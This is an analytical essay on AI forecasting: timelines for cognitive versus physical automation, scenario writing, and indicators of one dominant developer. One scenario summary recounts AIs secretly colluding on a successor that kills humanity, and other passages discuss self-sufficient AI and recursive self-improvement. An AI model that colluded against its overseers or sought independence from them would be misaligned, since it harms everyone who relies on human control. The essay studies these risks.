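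A limit a million years away is little help in planning for robots, but energy could set a nearer one. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the sun's entire output after 44 years. If it doubled every month, that would take less than four years. The doubling would then have to stop, whoever wins the AI race and however intelligent the winner is, though the economy might still grow by using energy better.

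Forecasts based on economics are weaker but cover more interesting things. Hanson expects ems' wages to fall close to the cost of running them. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and can earn $40. Anyone who can copy it will, and each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage, until it reaches about $2 and copying is no longer profitable. Hanson estimates that once firms can choose among ems copied from 1,000 different people, almost all wages will be within a factor of about four of the hardware cost.

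This argument depends on competition, though not on any insight into what ems think. A single company that controlled all the ems could make fewer copies and keep the price of their work high. The third stage therefore depends on the first, and Hanson's wage forecast is much safer under sustained diversity than on a winner-take-all path. Governments could also agree to restrict copying, but Hanson thinks they would struggle to enforce this because it would require intrusive surveillance everywhere.

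Selection pressure supports a third kind of claim. If the ems who work hardest get copied most, the population will soon be mostly hard workers, whatever the first ems were like. Biologists can likewise predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will leave resistant bacteria without knowing which mutation will spread.

Hanson's forecasts become less reliable as he adds details. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), argued that people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, in which case "at least 90%" of the book's details are wrong. Hanson's answer to the slavery question is that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. This is a fairly good defence of his wage forecast, since a slave's labour would also sell for roughly what it cost to provide. It is a weaker defence of his claims about em friendships, religion and politics,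 which depend on which people get copied and how much freedom they have. Caplan's 90% is a guess, but he is right that hundreds of later details can depend on one early assumption.

Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a 1% chance of happening, and that his scenario meets that threshold. He doesn't claim that the whole story is likely. The 1% figure is consistent with the conjunction rule, but it also makes the book hard to test, because nobody can score its forecasts if ems never arrive.

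Hanson's forecast also stops after the age of em, which he thinks might last only a year or two by the calendar, though much longer for ems that run faster than humans. He describes what comes next as "I know not what". He has usefully moved Vinge's limit one stage later, but he hasn't removed it.

### Order, date, speed and outcome

A forecaster can get the order of the stages right and still be badly wrong about everything else. Predictions about order stay reliable the longest because they only require judging which stage comes first. If AI progress slowed by half, cognitive and physical work would probably both be automated later, but in the same order.

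Forecasts of the order of stages are safest when one stage supplies something the next one needs. For example, robots can't run a whole supply chain before they can do factory work. Hanson's forecast of order was riskier because he expected ems (emulated human brains) to arrive when other AI was less than halfway to human ability, and neither technology depended on the other. As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models already do a good deal of programming and research. The claim that cognitive work changes before physical work falls between these cases. Robots need good software, but a government could keep AI out of offices and hospitals while subsidising it in factories.

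The speed of growth is harder to forecast. Hanson expects an economy run by ems to double every few weeks, while Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. If output doubled every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, compared with twofold at Binder's rate. Binder's estimate, which includes the industries that supply the factories, is more useful for the first few years, when technology will still resemble today's, but neither estimate is much use after that.

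Forecasts of when a stage will happen become unreliable sooner than forecasts of how fast it will proceed, because every earlier delay pushes the date back. An engineer can estimate how fast robots would multiply without knowing whether they will start in 2030 or 2060, but she needs both the speed and the start date to estimate when the hundred-millionth robot will be built.

Specific outcomes, such as which state will hold power, what goals it will pursue and how ordinary people will live, are the hardest to predict. They depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, and AI systems that don't exist yet may make some of them. Broad outcomes can be easier to predict than the events leading up to them. For example, if several competitors can copy AI workers freely, wages for the work those AIs can do should end up close to the cost of running them, however long that takes.

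## Expert forecasts and written scenarios, and how they have fared

Most published forecasts give a single date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they can't be used to test a sequence of stages. People also mean very different things by AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described a panel of investors and technologists she had joined in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. About seven of the ten panellists thought that AI able to do everything humans can do would probably exist by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how these views fit together, some panellists said that AGI more or less existed already.

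A few forecasters avoid the term and date the cognitive and physical stages separately.

### Six milestones

In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra asks what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers vanished. In farming, output would fall by 100%, because a tractor without people just sits in the field. Removing the machines instead would cut the harvest by well over 90%. (The two losses needn't add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.) She defines three thresholds:

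- Adequacy: the machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
- Parity: losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left. Chess is like this, because a human partner can only get in a strong program's way.

Cotra applies each threshold to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their suppliers and the power stations behind them.

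| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | by about 2028 | before mid-2032 |
| Parity | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | within another year | after mid-2032 |

The parity dates are her medians, meaning she sees a 50% chance of parity by then, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The other research dates are her rough guesses, and the remaining production dates follow from the order of the thresholds.

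Cotra expects this order because she thinks that once AIs lead AI research, they will learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and run mines. After that, production would mainly require building enough machines for them to control. People may not notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, puts research parity in early 2031 and a version of production parity in late 2034. His production milestone is harder than Cotra's because it includes the ability to win wars.

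The gap between these medians, about two and a half years for Cotra and nearly four for Greenblatt, overstates the wait they expect between the stages, as Greenblatt points out. For example, if the research milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 12 years, and production is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 9, the median for research is 4 years and the median for production is 11, because a long delay at either stage makes the total long. The medians are then 7 years apart, although the median wait between the stages is only 2 years. For another pair of milestones, Greenblatt's medians are three and a half years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years if the earlier one arrives before 2035.

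### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra's best-known physical milestone is *self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs and the machines that sustain it that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into chips and find new resources when the old ones ran out. This takes machinery as well as intelligence, so somebody must already have put AIs in charge of enough machines. She chose the milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

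At the start of 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She debated that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

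In the debate, Cotra gave AI self-sufficiency a 50% chance within ten years. That puts her median around 2036, about four years after her median for production parity. Yet AIs could hardly matter more than people in chip production if they couldn't make chips without human help. The definitions differ a little, since self-sufficiency requires indefinite growth, but her dates are probably uncertain by at least a few years.

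The two agree more than their dates suggest. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive skills within ten years. So both accept that cognitive skills will come before physical changes, and their disagreement is almost entirely about how long those changes will take to follow.

Lee relies heavily on two machines he has reported on, delivery robots and self-driving cars. Six years before the debate, he watched robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. A decade ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, but how long it would take to reach 99.99% was very hard to predict. Even if a humanoid could do everything a person can, Lee would expect another 10 to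 20 years to pass before there were hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

He also doubts that companies will want to automate the last part of each job. A robot bolted to the floor may do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person puts the box of parts beside it. Somebody also has to be at the mine in Chile to do the 1% of the work that its machines can't. Much of what chip workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with every machine and textbook intact.

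Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by the AI controlling them than by their hardware, and that training on a very wide range of physical tasks will fix this, as broad training did for writing and programming. She thinks AIs could learn the chip workers' unwritten knowledge because companies would pay to train them on it, or could work it out by trial and error. She also doesn't want to rule out that very intelligent AIs could bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory work that produces tiny self-copying machines.

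Lee's examples are good evidence that reliability and manufacturing take time, but weaker evidence against Cotra, because the people who built driverless cars didn't have the AI engineers she expects. Lee himself suspects that thin profits held back the delivery robots, whereas companies badly want more AI chips. But the incentive from that demand is strongest in chip factories. For the thousands of more ordinary parts and materials further up the supply chain, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that don't exist yet, which is the most speculative part of her case.

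Real-world testing could slow even very good AI engineers. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a driverless car has to learn from its failures on real roads, and how people may not want it tested around them. Chip production doesn't put bystanders at risk in this way, but a failed production run still causes delays.

Lee's 50 years is not a forecast of when the robot stage begins. If people did only 1% of each physical job, the same workforce could in principle support a hundred times the output. Physical production would then change enormously, even though self-sufficient AI might still be decades away. Lee expects AI to be able to run a society through workers with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace those workers. He thinks running a society this way would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra finds it plausible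 that robots could do so much of the work that only thousands would be needed.

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since been doubling about every five or six months. But most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing, as Denain and Rivière note, so Lee can reasonably wait until people buy them for work before changing his mind.

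### Panels and forecasting sites

Other forecasts cover one stage or the other, usually under a different definition.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than AI coding | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Cotra | AI research parity | early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | AI research parity | early 2031 |
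| Cotra | AI production parity | mid-2032 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt | Production parity, including war | late 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | about 50 years away |

The top row comes from Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his median from late 2029 to an earlier date. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his group's dates slightly earlier again.

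Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and the table shows its forecasts as of July 2026. To count as its "first general AI system", an AI must, among other things, pass a long conversation test and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. The "weakly general" question has no robot requirement. Some of the four years between the two dates may reflect doubts about robots, though the general AI question also has harder written tests. A single robot in a laboratory could meet the robot requirement, so October 2032 is not a forecast of when robots will be widely used.

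For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The paper defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its dates do not cover robots. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), not 50%.

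Differences in definition explain only part of the spread in the table. 80,000 Hours describes estimates of AI's effect on economic growth that range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. The forecasters have debated one another at length without converging.

Cotra suggests that the slow and fast camps start from different histories. The slow camp looks at the past century or more, in which rich economies have grown by about 2% a year and electricity, television and computers never visibly raised the rate. The fast camp looks at the past 10,000 years, in which growth has sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. Each camp also has a reason to discount the other's arguments. The slow camp has seen people predict revolutions before, and the fast camp has heard about many bottlenecks that did not hold growth anywhere near 2%. Another clever argument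 is therefore unlikely to change either side's view much, though a visible jump in growth should.

### How people write a scenario

Writing a scenario requires specifying details that a forecast date alone can leave vague. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote about one short period at a time, asking what would happen next given everything so far, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, and a separate company, FutureSearch, supplied its own forecasts.

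In the story, an American company automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research. It has superintelligent AI by the end of that year, with a Chinese rival months behind. From 2028, both governments let their AIs build robot factories in special economic zones, and the robot economy spreads rapidly. In one ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, which kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the American developer slows down and regains control of its AI, and the United States ends up as the leading power.

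Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to automate AI research first because it lets them go faster. He also expects very few distinct AIs at the top. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds make almost every important decision.

The title of *AI 2027* drew criticism because it suggests that 2027 was the authors' best guess. In a discussion under *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that the authors' median dates for a superhuman programmer were later, so "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". One reply was that 2027 was roughly each author's modal year, the most likely one. The mode comes before the median whenever long delays are possible. A story written period by period tends to have the same bias toward early dates, because an author who picks the most likely next step each time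 leaves out unlikely delays, one or two of which usually happen.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI 2027 is a forecast at all. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it a work of fiction and argues that it relies on narrative technique to persuade. He is right that the story persuades people in a way that a probability wouldn't. But Kokotajlo's team also published the model behind its dates, so others could check them, and a blogger called titotal found mistakes in the model. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the main correction would have delayed the median date for a superhuman programmer by about nine months.

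### Four scenarios compared

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, also from 2025, describes slower change and involves more actors. AI takes over technical work in the late 2020s, but in the early 2030s people still make the strategic decisions and the economy grows by only about 5% a year. The United States and China both remain powerful. By the late 2030s, robot factories are multiplying on Mars.

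*Android Dreams* appeared in November 2025, written by someone who had worked on robot AI at Tesla and the start-up Dyna. It forecasts embodied general intelligence by 2031 and more robots than people by 2045, according to Gold's *AI for robots future predictions*. If "robots" means humanoids, their number would have to double about 17 times from the end of 2026, or roughly every 13 months. That pace is close to the one-year doublings in the growth models, but it would have to continue for almost two decades.

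The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells five stories, each with two endings, that vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control AI. In *Plateau*, progress slows and AI stays decentralised. The ending depends on one huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, and by 2029 cheap local models are part of everyday life. If it succeeds, an open-weight developer matches the result within four months, hackers strip out that model's safeguards, and cyberattacks surge worldwide. Both endings have a similar number of developers, so keeping many developers in the field doesn't by itself determine whether people are safe.

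| Scenario | Order of stages | Powers left | Mass robotics | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Programming, AI research, then robots | One joint AI, or mainly the United States | from 2028 | about 2030 |
| Laine | Technical work, then robots | The United States and China | 2030s | 2040 |
| *Android Dreams* | Robot intelligence, then robot numbers | – | by 2045 | about 2045 |
| *Plateau* | Office and home software only | Many developers | none | 2029 |

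The scenarios that include both stages put cognitive work before robots. This agreement is weak evidence for that order, because the authors read and review one another's work. The scenarios differ far more on how many powers remain.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario from November 2025, suggests that the number of competitors could depend on the stage. Between 2028 and 2030, household robots become about as reliable and widely adopted as Waymo was in 2025. China has five times as much energy, talent and robots as the United States, but a fifth of the capital and computing power. Soon afterwards, the American technology giants narrow to a "Magnificent 4", while the race between the two countries stays open.

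### What a scenario can test

Writing a scenario out in full makes it easier to spot claims that don't fit together. One reader of Laine's scenario checked the claim that factories on Mars were on course to cover the planet by 2055. Mars has about 55 million square miles of surface, so one square mile of factories would have to double about 26 times, which fits the timeline at one doubling a year. Another reader objected to a passage in which AIs unite general relativity and quantum mechanics, because physicists already have plenty of candidate theories but lack experiments to choose between them. Laine replied that he had meant a new mathematical framework, and that a lack of data limits further progress in the story too.

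This kind of checking can show that a future is impossible or that a step is missing, but not that a future is likely. Every step in *Plateau* follows sensibly from the last, and by late 2026 its developers have run short of data and money. In reality, companies were spending perhaps $600 billion that year on AI equipment and buildings, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The Centre chose its five scenarios to be varied as well as plausible, so a wrong one doesn't discredit the set, and having five of them doesn't mean that each has a 20% chance.

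Scenario writers mostly stop soon after the robots arrive. Exhaustion may be one reason, but Laine gave a better one when discussing his scenario. He could see plausible arguments that the long run would bring either ruthless competition that forces everyone to pursue only growth, or a permanent order that nobody can change. An author who finds both outcomes plausible has little basis for continuing the scenario.

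### Forecasts about software

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the first year of *AI 2027* and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to the fictional automation of programming in March 2027 would take about 35 months and end in early 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast has since moved close to that date. Being a year late would still be impressive for such an extreme forecast, but it would be little evidence for the later chapters, because their predictions about a robot economy can't be tested yet.

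The 65% figure also depends on the measure used. A reader of the grading pointed to METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half the AI-written fixes that pass a standard test. The length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage fell from about 50 minutes under the test to 8 minutes when maintainers judged the fixes.

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. It describes, year by year, chatbots becoming popular and companies spending heavily on ever larger models. He got the general direction right but some details wrong. He expected AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero played it at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected more AI propaganda than has appeared so far. This is a good record for one forecaster, but people remember the essay because it did well,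 and nobody keeps a list of the 2021 scenarios that failed. The essay also has no robot stage, so it can't show how well he forecasts that part of the transformation.

Other forecasters have mostly been too cautious about software. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that its current expert panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

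Even some forecasters who expect rapid progress have underestimated it. In January 2026, when the best model could manage tasks of just under five hours on METR's measure, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. For programming tasks that a computer can easily check, Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's figures suggest. He now thinks the factor is around 20.

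It may be impossible to score Cotra's forecast of 24 hours precisely. Wiblin explains that the best models have reached the top of METR's scale, so we know little more than that they often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. He adds that the measure covers neatly specified technical work and requires success only half the time. For tasks at this 50% level, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds at a third, sometimes at another third and never at the rest, so a company would still need people for the last third.

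Forecasters also change their dates as the general mood about AI progress changes. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved later, to late 2029, and then earlier by more than a year. Wiblin had nearly finished a video on why AI timelines were getting longer when a new generation of coding agents led people to shorten them. Anyone reading a single month's forecast should probably allow for it to shift by a year or two.

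### Forecasts about machines, and about decades

Forecasts for machines, by contrast, have tended to be too optimistic. According to a post on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. His record is poor evidence about neutral experts because he was selling cars, but many people who weren't selling cars were also too optimistic.

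The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more careful. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel that run to 2050, and he has reviewed them every year since. His main lesson is that getting a machine to work for everyone is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He also thinks people wrongly assume that factories, supply chains and customer support will just appear. On his own Waymo ride, he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support before being dropped off somewhere other than his house.

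*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* says that forecasts of self-driving cars were too optimistic, while forecasts for artificial tasks were too pessimistic. A bar exam question contains everything a candidate needs to know about the case, but a lawyer with a real client has to find out the facts. Greenblatt's account of AI programming fits this pattern. When a computer can easily check the work, an AI can write its own tests, find its mistakes and try again for days, which a robot on a building site can't do.

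If this pattern holds, Cotra's research dates should move earlier and her production dates later, which would lengthen the time between the stages. This correction calls for some caution because Lee, Brooks and the pessimists about household robots all rely on the example of self-driving cars, so their warnings are much weaker evidence than several independent cases would be. Another reason is that in 2026 a general-purpose language model unexpectedly learned to steer robot arms.

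None of these records covers a forecast over decades. In his early studies, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) later examined predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

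The nuclear result is mildly encouraging for the rivalry claim. Advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, needs equipment that few countries can make and that is hard to hide, so a specialist can at least narrow down the contenders. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, where a forecaster who predicts no change is usually right. Predicting no change would not be a safe way to forecast the balance of power in 2050 if the robot population is doubling every year.

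## Observations that would tell the two paths apart

Nobody can forecast the balance of power in 2050 with much confidence, but events that are likely on one path and unlikely on the other can help people judge which path they are on.

### How far one observation should move anyone

To apply a likelihood ratio, a person writes her present belief as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

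Suppose she starts by giving sustained diversity and an eventual winner a 50% chance each (all percentages here are illustrative). She then sees the leading developer change every few months. This is weak evidence for diversity, as a close race is in general, because theories of a single winner also allow for it. If such frequent changes have an 80% chance under sustained diversity and a 60% chance under an eventual winner, her probability of sustained diversity rises only to 57%.

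One developer's lead might widen over several releases in a row while AI does most of the research. If this has a 5% chance of happening under sustained diversity and a 50% chance on the winner-take-all path, it is ten times as likely on the second path. A forecaster who saw it happen would then raise her probability of a winner from 50% to 91%.

The 5% has some basis, since four widenings in a row would happen about 6% of the time if each release were as likely to shrink the lead as to widen it. The 50% is more of a guess, because a winner might break away within a single release or buy its rivals. If the 5% should be 15%, her belief in a winner rises only to 77%. Even with the original figures, someone who began with a 10% belief in a winner would end at 53%.

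While people do most of the research, a widening lead may only mean that one company has more money. Once AI does most of it, frequent changes of leader become evidence for diversity, because the software feedback loop should by then be giving one company a growing lead. If such changes had a 70% chance under diversity and only a 20% chance under a later winner, seeing them would raise the probability of diversity from 50% to 78%.

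Ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent. More AI-led research, faster progress and enthusiastic staff at one laboratory may all be signs of the same change, so counting each in full would exaggerate the evidence.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much AI contributes to its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none was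 at AL5.

Anthropic rates itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of the progress. Staff probably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the next 26% may take longer.

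People also remain heavily involved. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the combined working hours of Anthropic's AI agents overtook those of its human staff in March 2026. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A sharp fall in that waiting time would be a better sign of a tightening feedback loop than another rise in the index.

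*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other measures, including capital's share of research spending. A laboratory that was replacing researchers with machines should spend a growing share of its budget on computing instead of salaries. That share would be harder to inflate than a self-rating because it comes from the accounts, although a fall in salaries or a rise in chip prices could also change it.

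None of these measures can distinguish the two paths if only one company publishes it. If AI led half the research at every major laboratory, the race could stay as close as before. A winner-take-all path requires one developer to be well ahead of the others in the share of its research that AI leads, and outsiders can't yet compare developers on this.

### Whether progress is speeding up

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't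 the cause.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, scores would have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

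That guess is hard to check. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

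A new method can also speed up progress without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several companies can adopt a method like that, so it doesn't necessarily widen any company's lead.

Companies' public statements may lag behind what they know. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, from which METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling, plausibly due to AI,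 of the fastest earlier pace (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If the pace only doubled, either the staff overestimate their gain or most of the work they speed up matters little to the final model.

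To test the rivalry claim, we need to know whether only Anthropic has sped up. If it alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, it would have gained a year of ordinary progress on everyone else by October 2026. Released models show no lead close to that size. In June, Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch's index, and Google says that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on a coding index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports this, also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. So the rivals probably sped up too, unless Anthropic's extra progress is mostly in models that it hasn't released.

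### What laboratories keep to themselves

METR's assessment covers three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they were better than any public model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the overall rate of progress hadn't changed. That argument is much harder to sustain when the internal models are included.

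The length of the delay can also be informative. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this and adds that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until it can better detect misuse.

A front-runner on the winner-take-all path would probably withhold its best models for longer and use them for research. Under sustained diversity, competitors should force it to release them within a few months or lose customers. However, a developer that withholds a model only to test its safety looks the same from outside.

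One way to tell the two paths apart is to watch how a developer divides its computing power between customers and research. If its best model were worth more as a researcher than as a product, the developer would shift computing power to research. The only evidence here points the other way. Research had the larger share of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 but only about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But those figures cover a single company and end before the acceleration found by METR was well under way.

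Another test is whether a rival releases a model as good as one that a lab is still keeping secret. If so, the lab's hidden lead was shorter than its delay in releasing the model.

Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies for these observations. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that information about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A lead that widens over several public releases is strong evidence, but it could come too late to be useful.

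### Who has the chips

A developer that is pulling away would probably need a growing share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
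| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The effective number of developers is about 4.5, out of a possible 5. If one developer had 70% and the others split the rest equally, it would be about 2.

This is fairly good evidence that no developer had cornered computing power a year ago, but the figures are rough enough that DeepMind could have been well ahead of OpenAI or well behind it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10–25% depending on how models sold through other companies are counted. The shares may also have shifted a good deal since then, because OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

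Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on chips it designs itself. Google would therefore be the developer best able to keep going if Nvidia's chips became scarce.

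Five large owners can still compete to rent out their chips, so the rise to 71% isn't alarming in itself. It would be more worrying if an owner with its own AI models refused to renew a rival's contract. A front-runner could also grow without taking chips from its rivals. Most AI chips probably don't go to frontier developers, so it could outbid the other users.

### Acquisitions and deals between rivals

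Nvidia acquired the chip start-up Groq in December 2025, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*. Researchers had cited Groq's chips more often than any other start-up's, though far less often than Nvidia's. The purchase removed a possible alternative to Nvidia but did not reduce the number of AI developers.

A deal would be much stronger evidence for a single winner if the leading developer bought another leading developer, or bought a supplier its rivals depended on and then cut them off. Even a merger of two developers could mislead, though, if one of them was about to fail and needed a buyer. That merger would confirm that the market can't support so many developers, but it wouldn't necessarily put the buyer further ahead of its remaining rivals.

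Some deals help rivals survive. SpaceX now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI models. A company that expected to win the race outright would be unlikely to do this. But the deal also suggests that SpaceX may be competing less seriously, so it could strengthen two developers and weaken a third. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November is also ambiguous, since it gives the company money to stay independent or to buy others.

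Companies can also gain control without buying other firms. The OECD fears, for instance, that the big cloud providers could favour their own models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern but notes that such practices are hard to observe, so a lack of public complaints is only weak evidence of fair competition.

### How fast methods spread

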